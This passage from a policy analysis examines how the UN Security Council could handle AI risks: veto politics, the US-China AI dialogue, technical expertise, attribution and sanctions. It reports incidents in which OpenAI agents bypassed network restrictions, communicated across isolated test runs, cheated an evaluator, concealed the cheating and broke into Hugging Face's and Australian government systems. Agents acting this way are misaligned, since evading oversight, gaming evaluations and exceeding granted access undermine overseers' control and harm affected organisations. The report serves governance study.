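On climate change, Russia objected to the Council as a forum, but on space it was willing to have the Council adopt rules if it preferred those rules. Its objection to the forum therefore seems to depend partly on the subject and on who proposes the text. A narrow AI resolution that Russia had helped to write, perhaps on terrorists' use of AI, would have a better chance of adoption than a broad one that Western members presented to it.

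China abstained both times. It may have had reservations about both drafts, but with Russia voting against them, it did not need to use its veto. Its past votes are therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it were the only permanent member opposed to a resolution on AI.

### Two AI powers with vetoes

The space draft mainly threatened the interests of one permanent member. Strict rules on frontier AI would affect at least two, since the companies building the most capable models are mostly American and Chinese. The permanent members negotiated resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, among themselves for months before the Council adopted it in 2004, and it did not restrict their own nuclear arsenals. A comparable resolution on AI developers would apply directly to companies that the American and Chinese governments regard as national assets.

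The United States and China would each check any draft resolution for ways it might favor the other. A limit on the computing power used to train models might preserve the American lead, while a duty to share technology might help China catch up. Even an incident-reporting rule could worry them, because a rival might learn from a detailed report what a new model can do. Even if the two governments agreed about the dangers of AI, such a resolution could fail because one of them thought it would lose more than the other.

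The rivalry between the United States and China has already reached the Council in other forms. In March 2026 the United States convened a briefing on energy and the critical minerals used in AI and other technologies, and warned that a highly concentrated market could enable political coercion. The implied target was China, which dominates the processing of many of these minerals.

The two governments have nevertheless agreed to talk about AI. President Xi began a state visit to Washington on 23 September 2026, the day the heads of three AI companies briefed the Council. The White House published the results of the visit late on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the results included a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents.

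The US and Chinese governments' accounts differ slightly. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. China's State Council used "AI" in its version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The State Council also said the next exchange would take place in November, while the White House said "by November".

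Neither government has published much about how the channel will work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. But in mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

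China and the United States also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Some experts told Wu that such steps mattered even though the summit had produced no major breakthrough. Just before the White House published the terms, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis happens.

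Progress since then is hard to judge. *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (The Star, 2026) reported that officials were discussing in October whether AI cooperation could be one of the results of the leaders' next meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two leaders were friendly in public when they met on 19 November but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Five days after the meeting, the Chinese-language article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described the next round of the AI dialogue as set for November. Abiri thought the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

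The arrangement could make a Council resolution easier to adopt. If the United States and China already warn each other about serious incidents, the two would have to do little that is new under a resolution encouraging other states to set up similar channels. But the arrangement could also make them less interested in the Council, since each would already have a direct line to the government it worries about most. The other 191 UN members have no part in the arrangement, and its published terms do not require either government to tell them or the Council about an incident, even one that affects their hospitals or power grids.

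Some proposals might avoid both vetoes. Morocco suggested in 2025 that the Council consider an approach like resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of non-state actors. Every state would have to pass and enforce laws, as it must under that resolution, but the laws would target terrorist groups. China has already asked the Council to pay attention to such groups' misuse of AI. The United States might accept such a resolution if it created no new international body. Agreement would be much harder if the resolution also required AI companies to restrict access to their models.

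### The case for keeping the veto

Defenders of the veto argue that it keeps the great powers in the UN. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, failed to do this. The United States never joined, Germany and Japan announced their withdrawal in 1933, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939. No permanent member has left the UN. The veto also prevents the Council from ordering action against a nuclear-armed permanent member. Such an order could turn a diplomatic defeat into a war.

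The argument that the veto mostly stops resolutions that would not have worked anyway is fairly strong for binding rules on frontier AI. If the Council could override an American objection and require the United States to license its AI companies, the other members would have no realistic way to enforce the rule, and the United States might ignore it or stop cooperating with the UN on AI altogether. A rule that left out either leading AI power would also fail to control much of the risk.

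The argument for the veto is weaker for modest measures. The Secretary-General's report on climate risks would not have threatened Russia's security or started a war, and a similar report on AI would not endanger the United States or China. Permanent members can also use the veto to avoid scrutiny, and Russia has used it to end expert panels on Syria and North Korea. A veto limited to sanctions and the use of force would still protect the great powers from the outcomes they fear most. But limiting the veto would require an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

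### What other states can do after a veto

In April 2022 the General Assembly decided to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the matter. The debate lets every UN member speak and puts some pressure on the vetoing state to explain itself. The Assembly met in May 2024 after the veto of the draft resolution on outer space, and that December it adopted its own resolution on weapons of mass destruction in outer space. It could also adopt a resolution on AI, though this would only be a recommendation.

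The rule applies only when a permanent member casts a veto. If a sponsor drops a resolution on AI because it expects a veto, or if a single member blocks a presidential statement, there is no automatic debate in the Assembly. The rule gives sponsors a new reason to call a vote even when they expect a veto, because the veto would guarantee an Assembly debate. An elected member near the end of its term, with little left to lose on the Council, might find this worthwhile.

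Under Uniting for Peace, a procedure the General Assembly created in 1950, the Assembly can meet in emergency session when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call the session. The Council's vote to do so is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. In February 2022 the Council called such a session on Ukraine by eleven votes to one, with Russia against and three members abstaining. Days later, 141 states voted in the Assembly to deplore Russia's invasion.

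After a major AI-enabled attack, the Assembly could use this procedure to recommend sanctions or, in the gravest cases, the use of force, though it could not order either. In a loss-of-control incident, it could recommend that states disconnect infected servers, but the countries that most needed persuading could refuse. The procedure is also poorly suited to setting general rules on AI, because it requires a situation that at least appears to threaten the peace.

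Reviving the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain would help with investigations, because the rule covers decisions under Chapter VI, including the power to investigate in Article 34. A permanent member accused of an AI-enabled cyberattack could then no longer veto an inquiry, although it could still veto sanctions. It would probably deny being a party to a dispute. That denial would be more plausible if a company had lost control of an AI system, because the company's home government could say that it had no quarrel with anyone and was dealing with an accident.

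## Who gives the Council technical knowledge of AI

Council members have to judge how dangerous an AI incident is before they vote on it. They get their knowledge of AI from their own governments, from UN officials whose main work is something else, and from guests the Council's president invites for a day.

### What members would need to know

The breach of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 gives an idea of how much Council members would have to understand. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions between May and July and communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, all without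 a human directing the individual steps.

If a government had taken the Hugging Face breach to the Council in July, members would have needed to know whether the agents could have broken into a hospital or a power company just as easily, or whether Hugging Face was unusually vulnerable. They could not have learned this from an account of one breach. Engineers would have had to test the same model against other kinds of defences and report how often it succeeded.

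Test results also need interpreting. A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. A reassuring score is weaker evidence if the model may have cheated, as these agents did. States have no common method for such tests, and Xinhua reported that Guterres was still asking them in November to agree on one.

Members would then have to decide how serious the incident was compared with others. Governments rate nuclear accidents on a seven-level international scale, so a diplomat with no training in physics can tell that a level-seven accident is a catastrophe. Governments have no such scale for AI, which is partly why Altman asked for a classification scheme in September.

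Council members may not learn of some incidents for months. On the day Altman briefed the Council, the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the breach happened in June and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

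### A dispute over the July breach

Experts broadly agree on what the agents did in July but not on how to explain it. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Scientific Panel said the "default interpretation" was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Its graver concern was that companies' current training methods can give agents unintended goals, and that agents may then deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system that had the wrong goal, was capable enough to pursue it and ran somewhere that let it do so. In his view, this case met all three conditions.

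In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system did what its makers built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and leaves the rules weak. They would rather hold the company liable than look for a technical fix. They also object to the Panel's psychological language, such as its account of agents making a "sacrifice" for the group. They think the text agents write reflects the agents' training data and input, and is not evidence of intentions.

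They are probably right that such language can mislead diplomats, but a hospital suffers the same harm whether or not the agent that shut down its systems had a goal in any human sense. The two sides also disagree less than they appear to, since the Panel identified poor security as the immediate lesson. It discussed civil liability too, though it doubted that courts could easily establish causation or that one company could cover very large losses.

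The remedy depends on which of these explanations is correct. If the main cause was careless security, the United States could deal with OpenAI under its own law, and the Council would have little to add. If it was training methods used across the industry, similar incidents could start in any country with a frontier developer, and the case for international action would be stronger. Council members would need someone to explain both possibilities and the evidence for each.

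### Diplomats and UN staff

Council members' missions in New York differ greatly in size. The permanent members have large missions and can call on specialised agencies at home, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. In a small mission, the diplomat who follows AI is likely to cover several other subjects. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a country of about 110,000 people, sat on the Council in 2020 and 2021. A country that small would probably have to rely on larger members to explain a frontier model. The best informed of those members would be the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models.

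Elected members also have little time to build knowledge. Five of the ten leave every December, and none of the ten that heard Altman and Amodei in September 2026 will be on the Council in January 2028. Diplomats from the permanent members change posts too, but their missions keep the files and contacts.

Several UN bodies know part of the subject. The Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) deals with all weapons, from nuclear arms to rifles. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) publishes research on new military technology, but warning the Council is not its job. The Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED) mainly assesses how states carry out the Council's counter-terrorism resolutions and has worked with technology companies on terrorists' use of the internet.

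The experts who monitor sanctions have probably given the Council its most concrete information about the misuse of AI. Security Council Report describes their findings on groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Al-Shabaab, a Somali armed group, reportedly used AI to translate its messages into several languages. Islamic State experimented with AI-generated documents to get past identity checks, and circulated advice on using ChatGPT without being detected. This evidence is useful, but it concerns terrorists' use of widely available products. Assessing a new frontier model would take different skills.

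A case from Libya shows the limits of this expertise. In March 2021, the experts monitoring sanctions there reported that armed drones had hunted down retreating forces the year before, and that the weapons could attack without a data connection to their operator. But they did not establish how much humans were involved in individual attacks, which is the main thing the Council would need to know to decide whether a machine had chosen its own targets.

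UN staff are also learning about AI by using it. The departments for political affairs and peacekeeping have tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant and simple agents that retrieve information or help with routine reports. The peacekeeping mission in Cyprus is building an agent to search its historical data. Working with these tools should make staff more familiar with AI's everyday errors, but it will not teach them how to judge whether a company has lost control of a model.

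The NYU Center on International Cooperation concluded in September 2026 that the Council "lacks structured access to technical expertise on AI-related risks", and put this first among the five practical gaps it listed. Security Council Report had reached a similar conclusion in March, giving the example of a cyber incident at an energy facility that could endanger civilians, breach sanctions, involve terrorists and affect a peacekeeping mission at once. Each existing body would examine only the part within its mandate. The informal expert group that first met in November might help combine their work, but it is too new to judge.

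### Briefers from AI companies

Between July 2023 and September 2026, the Council heard from at least nine outside experts at its formal meetings on AI. Five worked for AI companies: Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yann LeCun of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. All four companies are based in the United States, and none of the experts came from a Chinese AI company.

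Only companies can give the Council their records of what an agent did, their unpublished test results, and some idea of what their next models will be able to do. The September 2026 briefing was especially useful because France had invited the heads of both companies involved in the July breach, so members could compare the account of the company that lost control of its agents with the victim's.

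These executives had a conflict of interest, since they were describing risks that their own companies create and proposing rules that would apply to those companies. The day before the briefing, an OpenAI executive told reporters that Altman would urge world leaders to adopt benchmarks for AI capabilities and company safeguards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. Common benchmarks are a reasonable idea, but OpenAI would have a large commercial stake in which ones governments chose.

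Warnings can also serve a company's interests. Tucker and colleagues argue that AI companies present failures of testing and oversight as startling machine behaviour, and that competitors then publicise their own problems, which makes all their models seem more powerful. This argument has some merit, but admitting to a breach also invites lawsuits and regulation, and a company that only wanted publicity could find safer ways to get it.

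Companies' interests also differ. LeCun played down existential risk in 2024, and Amodei warned of it in 2026. Delangue, whose company runs a platform for sharing AI models, recommended more open-source AI. The advice members hear therefore depends heavily on which companies the president invites.

Inviting academics reduces this problem but does not remove it. The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, 2026) lists the affiliations of its chair, Yoshua Bengio, as the Université de Montréal, the research institute Mila and LawZero. Bengio has no product to sell, but he does have a position in the debate. He founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop AI that is safe by design, and in September he asked the Council to support agreements promoting such methods.

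Briefings make it hard to test what any of these people say, because experts speak first and members then deliver statements they have usually prepared. Closed meetings allow more questioning. Security Council Report says the closed Arria-formula meeting with social media companies in 2021 appears to have allowed a more candid discussion of their internal policies than a public one would have. The Council could also pair each company with an outside investigator. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July breach and could have described its findings alongside Altman.

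### The Scientific Panel

The UN's best source of independent advice on AI is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created on 26 August 2025. It has 40 experts from all regions. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa of the Philippines, according to a UN transcript. The panel replaced a 39-member body that Guterres had appointed for one year in 2023, which included company executives and government officials.

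The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, including security, human rights and the economy, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also describes a problem that applies directly to the Council, which is that governments need scientific evidence before they make rules for AI but may miss the chance to act if they wait until the evidence is conclusive.

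Between annual reports, the Panel publishes thematic briefs on fast-moving subjects. The first, on the July breach, came out on 21 September, two days before the Council's briefing on frontier AI. The Panel based it on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. It suggested that keeping AI safe may no longer be a job for companies alone and may be becoming a matter of "collective security", which comes close to saying that the Council should take an interest.

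The Panel's mandate limits how much more it can help the Council. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the mandate as strictly scientific and non-political, and says the Panel should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The brief therefore contains no recommendations and no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is. Security Council Report notes that governments set the Panel up for the non-military domain, so the Panel can help the Council with a commercial model that escapes human control, but much less with an AI system that chooses bombing targets.

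The Panel has no formal channel to the Council. Its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May 2027. Bengio spoke to the Council in September because France invited him, and the Council's next president can choose someone else. The Council could fix this fairly easily by inviting a Panel co-chair to speak after each report or brief, since inviting a speaker is a procedural decision.

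The Panel took around two months to publish its brief on the July breach, which is quick for a committee of 40 but would be too slow for an attack still spreading through hospital networks. The Panel also has no power to demand records from a company, so it could have little to analyse if a developer were less cooperative than OpenAI.

A closer link to the Council would carry a risk for the Panel as well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that bodies like the Panel must balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy, and lose authority when they fail to. If the Security Council asked the Panel whether an incident amounted to a threat to the peace, any answer would please some permanent members and anger others. It would be safer for the Security Council to ask what happened and how confident the Panel is in its findings, and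 leave the legal judgement to governments.

### What the weapons inspectors had

The Council has had far better technical help on other subjects. The strongest example is the inspection of Iraq's weapons programmes, which began after the 1991 Gulf War and resumed in November 2002. A more modest example is the group of experts that supports the 1540 Committee, which oversees the resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

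| | Iraq inspectors, 2002–2003 | 1540 Committee's experts | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measurements | Fixed limits, such as a 150 km range for missiles | A standard checklist of national laws and controls | No agreed tests or scale of severity |
| Legal access | Entry to any site without notice | Reports from every state, with visits by invitation | Whatever companies and governments choose to share |
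| Staff | About 100 inspectors in Iraq by January 2003 | Up to nine experts | No dedicated experts |

Agreed measurements let the inspectors in Iraq reach conclusions that were hard to dispute. The Council had banned Iraq from having missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. In February 2003, a panel of missile experts concluded that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 could fly farther than that, and Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March. An inspector of frontier AI would have no such limit to check against, because governments have not agreed how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous.

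Legal access may be even harder to reproduce. Iraq accepted inspections because it had lost a war and faced sanctions and the threat of another war. The Council could not put the United States or China in that position. Even with that access, inspectors did not get Iraq to admit it had run an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995. A company can copy or move a model much more easily than Iraq could hide a factory.

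The 1540 experts are a more realistic model for AI. They compare each state's laws with the resolution's requirements. This takes legal knowledge but no right to enter laboratories. A similar group could record which countries require AI companies to report serious incidents or test for dangerous capabilities. It would help the Council find gaps in national laws, though it could not tell members during a crisis what a particular model was doing.

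### Whether political will matters more

The NYU Center on International Cooperation blames a lack of political will more than missing institutions, and the history of the 1540 Committee supports this. Council members decided they wanted the rules and adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, then recruited the experts. The lack of AI expertise is also partly a political choice, since members removed the language on expert advice from the Swiss statement on science in 2024.

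North Korea's cyberattacks are a good test of whether technical knowledge leads to action, because the Council had detailed knowledge of them. For years, a panel of experts documented how North Korea stole money online to help pay for its weapons programmes, and in some reporting periods it put the proceeds at more than a billion dollars. In May 2022 the United States proposed a resolution that would have sanctioned the Lazarus Group, a hacking unit linked to North Korean intelligence, and called on states to stop North Koreans from using their territory for such attacks. The language on cyberattacks had strong support, and thirteen members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it. Two years later, Russia vetoed the panel's renewal.

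A lack of political will therefore explains the absence of a Council resolution on AI better than a lack of knowledge does. More knowledge would not have changed Kratsios's objection to global governance or Russia's view that AI belongs in other forums. But it might make other objections harder to defend. In 2024, China called ransomware attacks on hospitals "highly specialized and technical" and suggested discussing them in more specialised bodies, an argument that would be weaker if the Council had its own specialists.

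Technical knowledge would matter most to undecided members. In early 2003, the United States and Britain wanted the Council to clear the way for an invasion of Iraq. UN inspectors had found no stockpiles of banned weapons and wanted more time, and elected members such as Chile and Mexico were unwilling to cut the inspections short despite heavy American pressure. Facing a French veto threat and short of the nine votes they needed, the sponsors dropped their draft resolution and invaded anyway. Still, the inspectors' reports had given smaller states an independent basis for withholding their support. In a dispute over an AI incident, undecided members would have no comparable source for checking what Washington or Beijing told them.

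## Proof, private companies and enforcement after an AI incident

Before the Council could punish anyone for an AI incident, its members would have to agree on who caused it. For the technical part of attribution, investigators trace the act to the machines and people behind it. For the legal part, lawyers assess whether a state is responsible. Complaints to the Council about cyberattacks have often ended with the accused denying responsibility. AI incidents present a further difficulty because the culprit may be a company that never meant to attack anyone.

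### From a machine to a state

Technical attribution starts with digital traces such as server logs. An attacker can route an operation through other people's computers, or plant clues that point to another country. The evidence is often spread across several countries, and private companies own much of the infrastructure that holds it. Security Council Report points out that even if investigators trace an operation to a particular device, they may still not know who ordered it.

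When an autonomous agent causes an incident, finding its operator may reveal nothing about intent, since the agent may have acted without orders. But developers can record an agent's steps in detail, and if they keep and share those records, investigators may learn more than they would about a human hacker.

The legal stage relies mostly on articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for what its armed forces and intelligence services do, even when they exceed their orders. If an intelligence officer launched an AI agent against a foreign ministry and the agent went on to disable a hospital, the officer's state would probably be responsible for both.

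The main test of whether a state is responsible for private conduct is whether it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct. The International Court of Justice applied this test strictly in 1986, when it held that the United States was not responsible for the Contra rebels' abuses in Nicaragua merely because it had financed, trained and equipped them. A government that had only subsidised an AI company would be even less likely to be responsible for the company's conduct.

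The Council does not have to meet a court's standard of proof. In March 1992 it imposed sanctions on Libya, which had refused to hand over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. A court convicted one of them almost nine years later. An Article 39 determination also does not require the Council to identify a culprit, since it concerns the danger. Weak attribution is therefore mainly a political obstacle, because a member that does not want to act can always ask for more proof.

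### When a state answers for a company

A state can be responsible for failing to prevent harm even if it did not cause it. The best precedent dates from 1946, when mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain took the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed a finding that Albania must have known about the mines. Two weeks later, the Council recommended that the two governments go to the International Court of Justice. In 1949 the Court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning.

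The Trail Smelter arbitration is closer to the case of an AI company. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged farms and forests in Washington State, and in 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration. The United States and China do not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a country harmed by an American or Chinese AI company would usually need the consent of that company's government to bring a case there.

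UN members have also agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" involving information technology. This norm is voluntary, and a government could argue that it doesn't cover a private company's AI accident because, strictly speaking, only states commit internationally wrongful acts.

Based on what is publicly known, the United States would probably not be responsible for the conduct of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. It did not direct the tests, and nothing suggests that it knew about the Hugging Face breach at the time. OpenAI's employees were unaware of the breach for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

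A second incident of the same kind would make a stronger case, because the American government now knows that such agents can escape. It has also begun to vet advanced models before release, which in principle gives it more knowledge of the danger. But the vetting might not have prevented the July breach, because one of the models involved was still in internal testing, according to ABC7's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026).

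A government can also make private conduct its own by endorsing it. After students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and kept it going, and the International Court of Justice ruled that it was an act of the state from that point on. If a government stopped a company from shutting down a runaway model because the model was damaging a rival, lawyers could make a similar argument.

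### Georgia, Albania and Lebanon

Georgia waited about four months to tell the Council about the cyberattack of October 2019. It wrote to the Council on 21 February 2020, the day after Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia, but did not formally ask for a meeting. Members discussed the attack privately on 5 March. Russia said that nobody had produced any evidence.

The best evidence about a cyberattack is often hard to present in public because it comes from intelligence agencies, which may have to reveal how they got it to convince others. Governments that already trust those agencies will accept their conclusion, but the rest can reasonably say they have seen no proof.

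In July 2022, hackers attacked the Albanian government's computer systems. Microsoft helped to investigate and concluded that the Iranian government had sponsored the hackers. Albania complained about Iran in a letter to the Security Council on 9 September, and Iran denied the accusation a day later. Albania was an elected member of the Council at the time and could easily have asked for a meeting, but the Council is not known to have met on the attack.

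Albania did not call the incident a "use of force" or an "armed attack". Security Council Report found the same caution in letters from several other countries. Albania belongs to NATO, and calling the incident an armed attack would have raised the question of whether its allies had to help defend it. A government may therefore understate an incident's legal seriousness even when it is confident who was behind it.

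Lebanon got a meeting much faster. The devices exploded on 17 and 18 September 2024, Lebanon wrote to the Council on 19 September, and the Council met the next day. Nobody had yet proved who was responsible, but in November Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the operation. Someone had hidden explosives in the devices before they reached their users, though Lebanon had described the operation as a cyberattack.

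The Council adopted nothing on the explosions. Several members spoke about the harm that malicious use of technology can cause. Russia encouraged Lebanon to use a UN directory of national contact points for cyber incidents to clarify what had happened. By January 2026, 121 states had nominated a contact for the directory.

Albania probably had better evidence of who was responsible than Lebanon did, but the Council met for Lebanon. Dozens of deaths, a member willing to press the request and a war already on the agenda seem to have mattered more than the quality of the evidence.

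### The breaches by OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems around the weekend of 11 July 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced the following week that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. Co-founder Clément Delangue also suspected a frontier AI company because the agent was so sophisticated, but Hugging Face had not identified which one. James (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face it was responsible. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

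Hugging Face also needed AI to investigate. According to James, two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. This worked for a private company, but in a Council dispute between the United States and China, either government might object to evidence analysed with the other's technology.

Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The victim and the company responsible were both American, so there was no obvious dispute between states to bring to the Council. No government is known to have asked for a meeting on the breach. The Council heard about it at France's briefing on frontier AI in September, about two months later.

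The second breach did cross a border. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a health statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. The data concerned spending on health and medicines, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institution. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three other government systems might also have been affected.

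Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

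Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. The next day in New York, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to Sam Altman and then told the public about the breach, 97 days after it happened. He also described the incident in a speech at the UN.

Australia is not known to have complained to the Council and has responded mostly at home. The government set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach. A domestic response was probably sensible for an intrusion that exposed statistics, but after a more serious one, a government would still have to choose between responding at home and complaining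 to the Council.

| Case | Who gave notice | Delay after the harm | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2019 | Georgia told the Council | About four months | Private discussion 13 days after the letter |
| Albania, 2022 | Albania told the Council | About eight weeks | No known meeting |
| Lebanon, 2024 | Lebanon told the Council | One day after the second explosions | Formal meeting the next day, with no text adopted |
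| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI told Hugging Face | About ten days | No known meeting on the breach, but a general briefing on frontier AI two months later |
| Australia, 2026 | OpenAI told Services Australia | 12 weeks | No known meeting on the breach |

In both 2026 cases, attribution depended on OpenAI admitting what its agents had done. Without its email, Australia might never have known about the breach. A company facing ruinous lawsuits, or one whose government wanted the matter kept quiet, might not admit what happened. The UN directory of contact points would not solve this, because it connects governments and does not require companies to report.

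### The strike on Minab

Technical attribution is simpler when a country's own forces carry out an attack, but AI's role may still be disputed. The clearest recent example is the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Maven, AI-enabled software from the American company Palantir, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

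Press reports citing US officials have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in June (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

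This dispute does not change who is legally responsible for the strike, because the United States is responsible for what its armed forces do whether an officer relied on an outdated map, a colleague or software. The role of AI does matter in judging whether those planning the attack took the precautions that the laws of war require. It also matters for prevention, since better maps would not help if officers were approving the software's suggestions too quickly to check them.

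Answering those questions would require records of what the software recommended, what its users saw and how long they spent on the decision. The US military would hold most of that evidence, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The Council is not known to have ordered an investigation, and the United States could veto one. Without American cooperation, the Council has little chance of finding out whether a supplier's model was involved if the supplier's own chief executive does not know.

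### Two investigations that Russia ended

By the end of 2016 the Council's joint team on chemical attacks in Syria had blamed government forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one attack with mustard gas. In February 2017 Western members proposed sanctions on Syrians and companies linked to the government's chemical weapons. Nine members voted for the draft, but Russia and China vetoed it, so the Council could not act on the team's findings.

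That April, a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun killed dozens of people. On 24 October Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the team's mandate, two days before the team reported that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia vetoed two more attempts in November, the last of them a 30-day extension that twelve members supported. It said the investigation was deeply flawed, partly because the team had not visited the site of the attack. The vetoes ended the mandate, so the team could not address this criticism.

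The UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea ended in a similar way. On 28 March 2024 thirteen Security Council members voted to renew it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal, and the mandate expired a month later. Russia argued that the sanctions had failed and needed a time limit. It also had a direct interest, because the panel had been investigating reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons.

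The NYU Center on International Cooperation recommends using expert bodies like these more often to monitor violations that involve technology. This is reasonable because sanctions experts have already gathered useful evidence on cybercrime and AI. But a permanent member can close such a body if it investigates that member or its allies too closely.

The Syria team and the North Korea panel both needed regular renewal, which gave Russia several chances to end them. The sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, so they stay in force unless the Council passes a new resolution to lift them, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. An open-ended AI investigation would have the same protection, but permanent members that know this would probably insist on an expiry date.

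States have partly replaced both bodies. In 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons let its staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a team to monitor the North Korea sanctions. AI has no equivalent of the chemical weapons organisation, which is backed by a treaty and has laboratories ready to analyse samples.

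### What the Council could enforce

Sanctions on people and companies would be the most familiar measure. The Council could freeze the assets of a firm that sold hacking agents to a terrorist group, or ban its directors from travelling. This would work best against small suppliers and front companies. The United States and China could veto sanctions on their leading developers, and Britain, France and Russia could do the same for their own firms.

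Even if no permanent member vetoed them, sanctions on a large developer would be awkward. A strict asset freeze could stop customers in every country, including hospitals and governments that had done nothing wrong, from paying for its services. The company could also challenge the freeze in court, and would have every reason to if it had billions of dollars and could plausibly claim that its breach was an accident. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's al-Qaeda list, because he had not been able to see and contest the evidence.

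The Council could also restrict chips and computing power, which advanced AI needs in large quantities. It already did this to North Korea in December 2017, when it banned exports to the country in two broad customs categories that include computers and integrated circuits. A few companies make most advanced chips, so a similar embargo on another isolated state would be feasible. It would also have to cover cloud services, because a buyer without chips can rent access to a data centre abroad.

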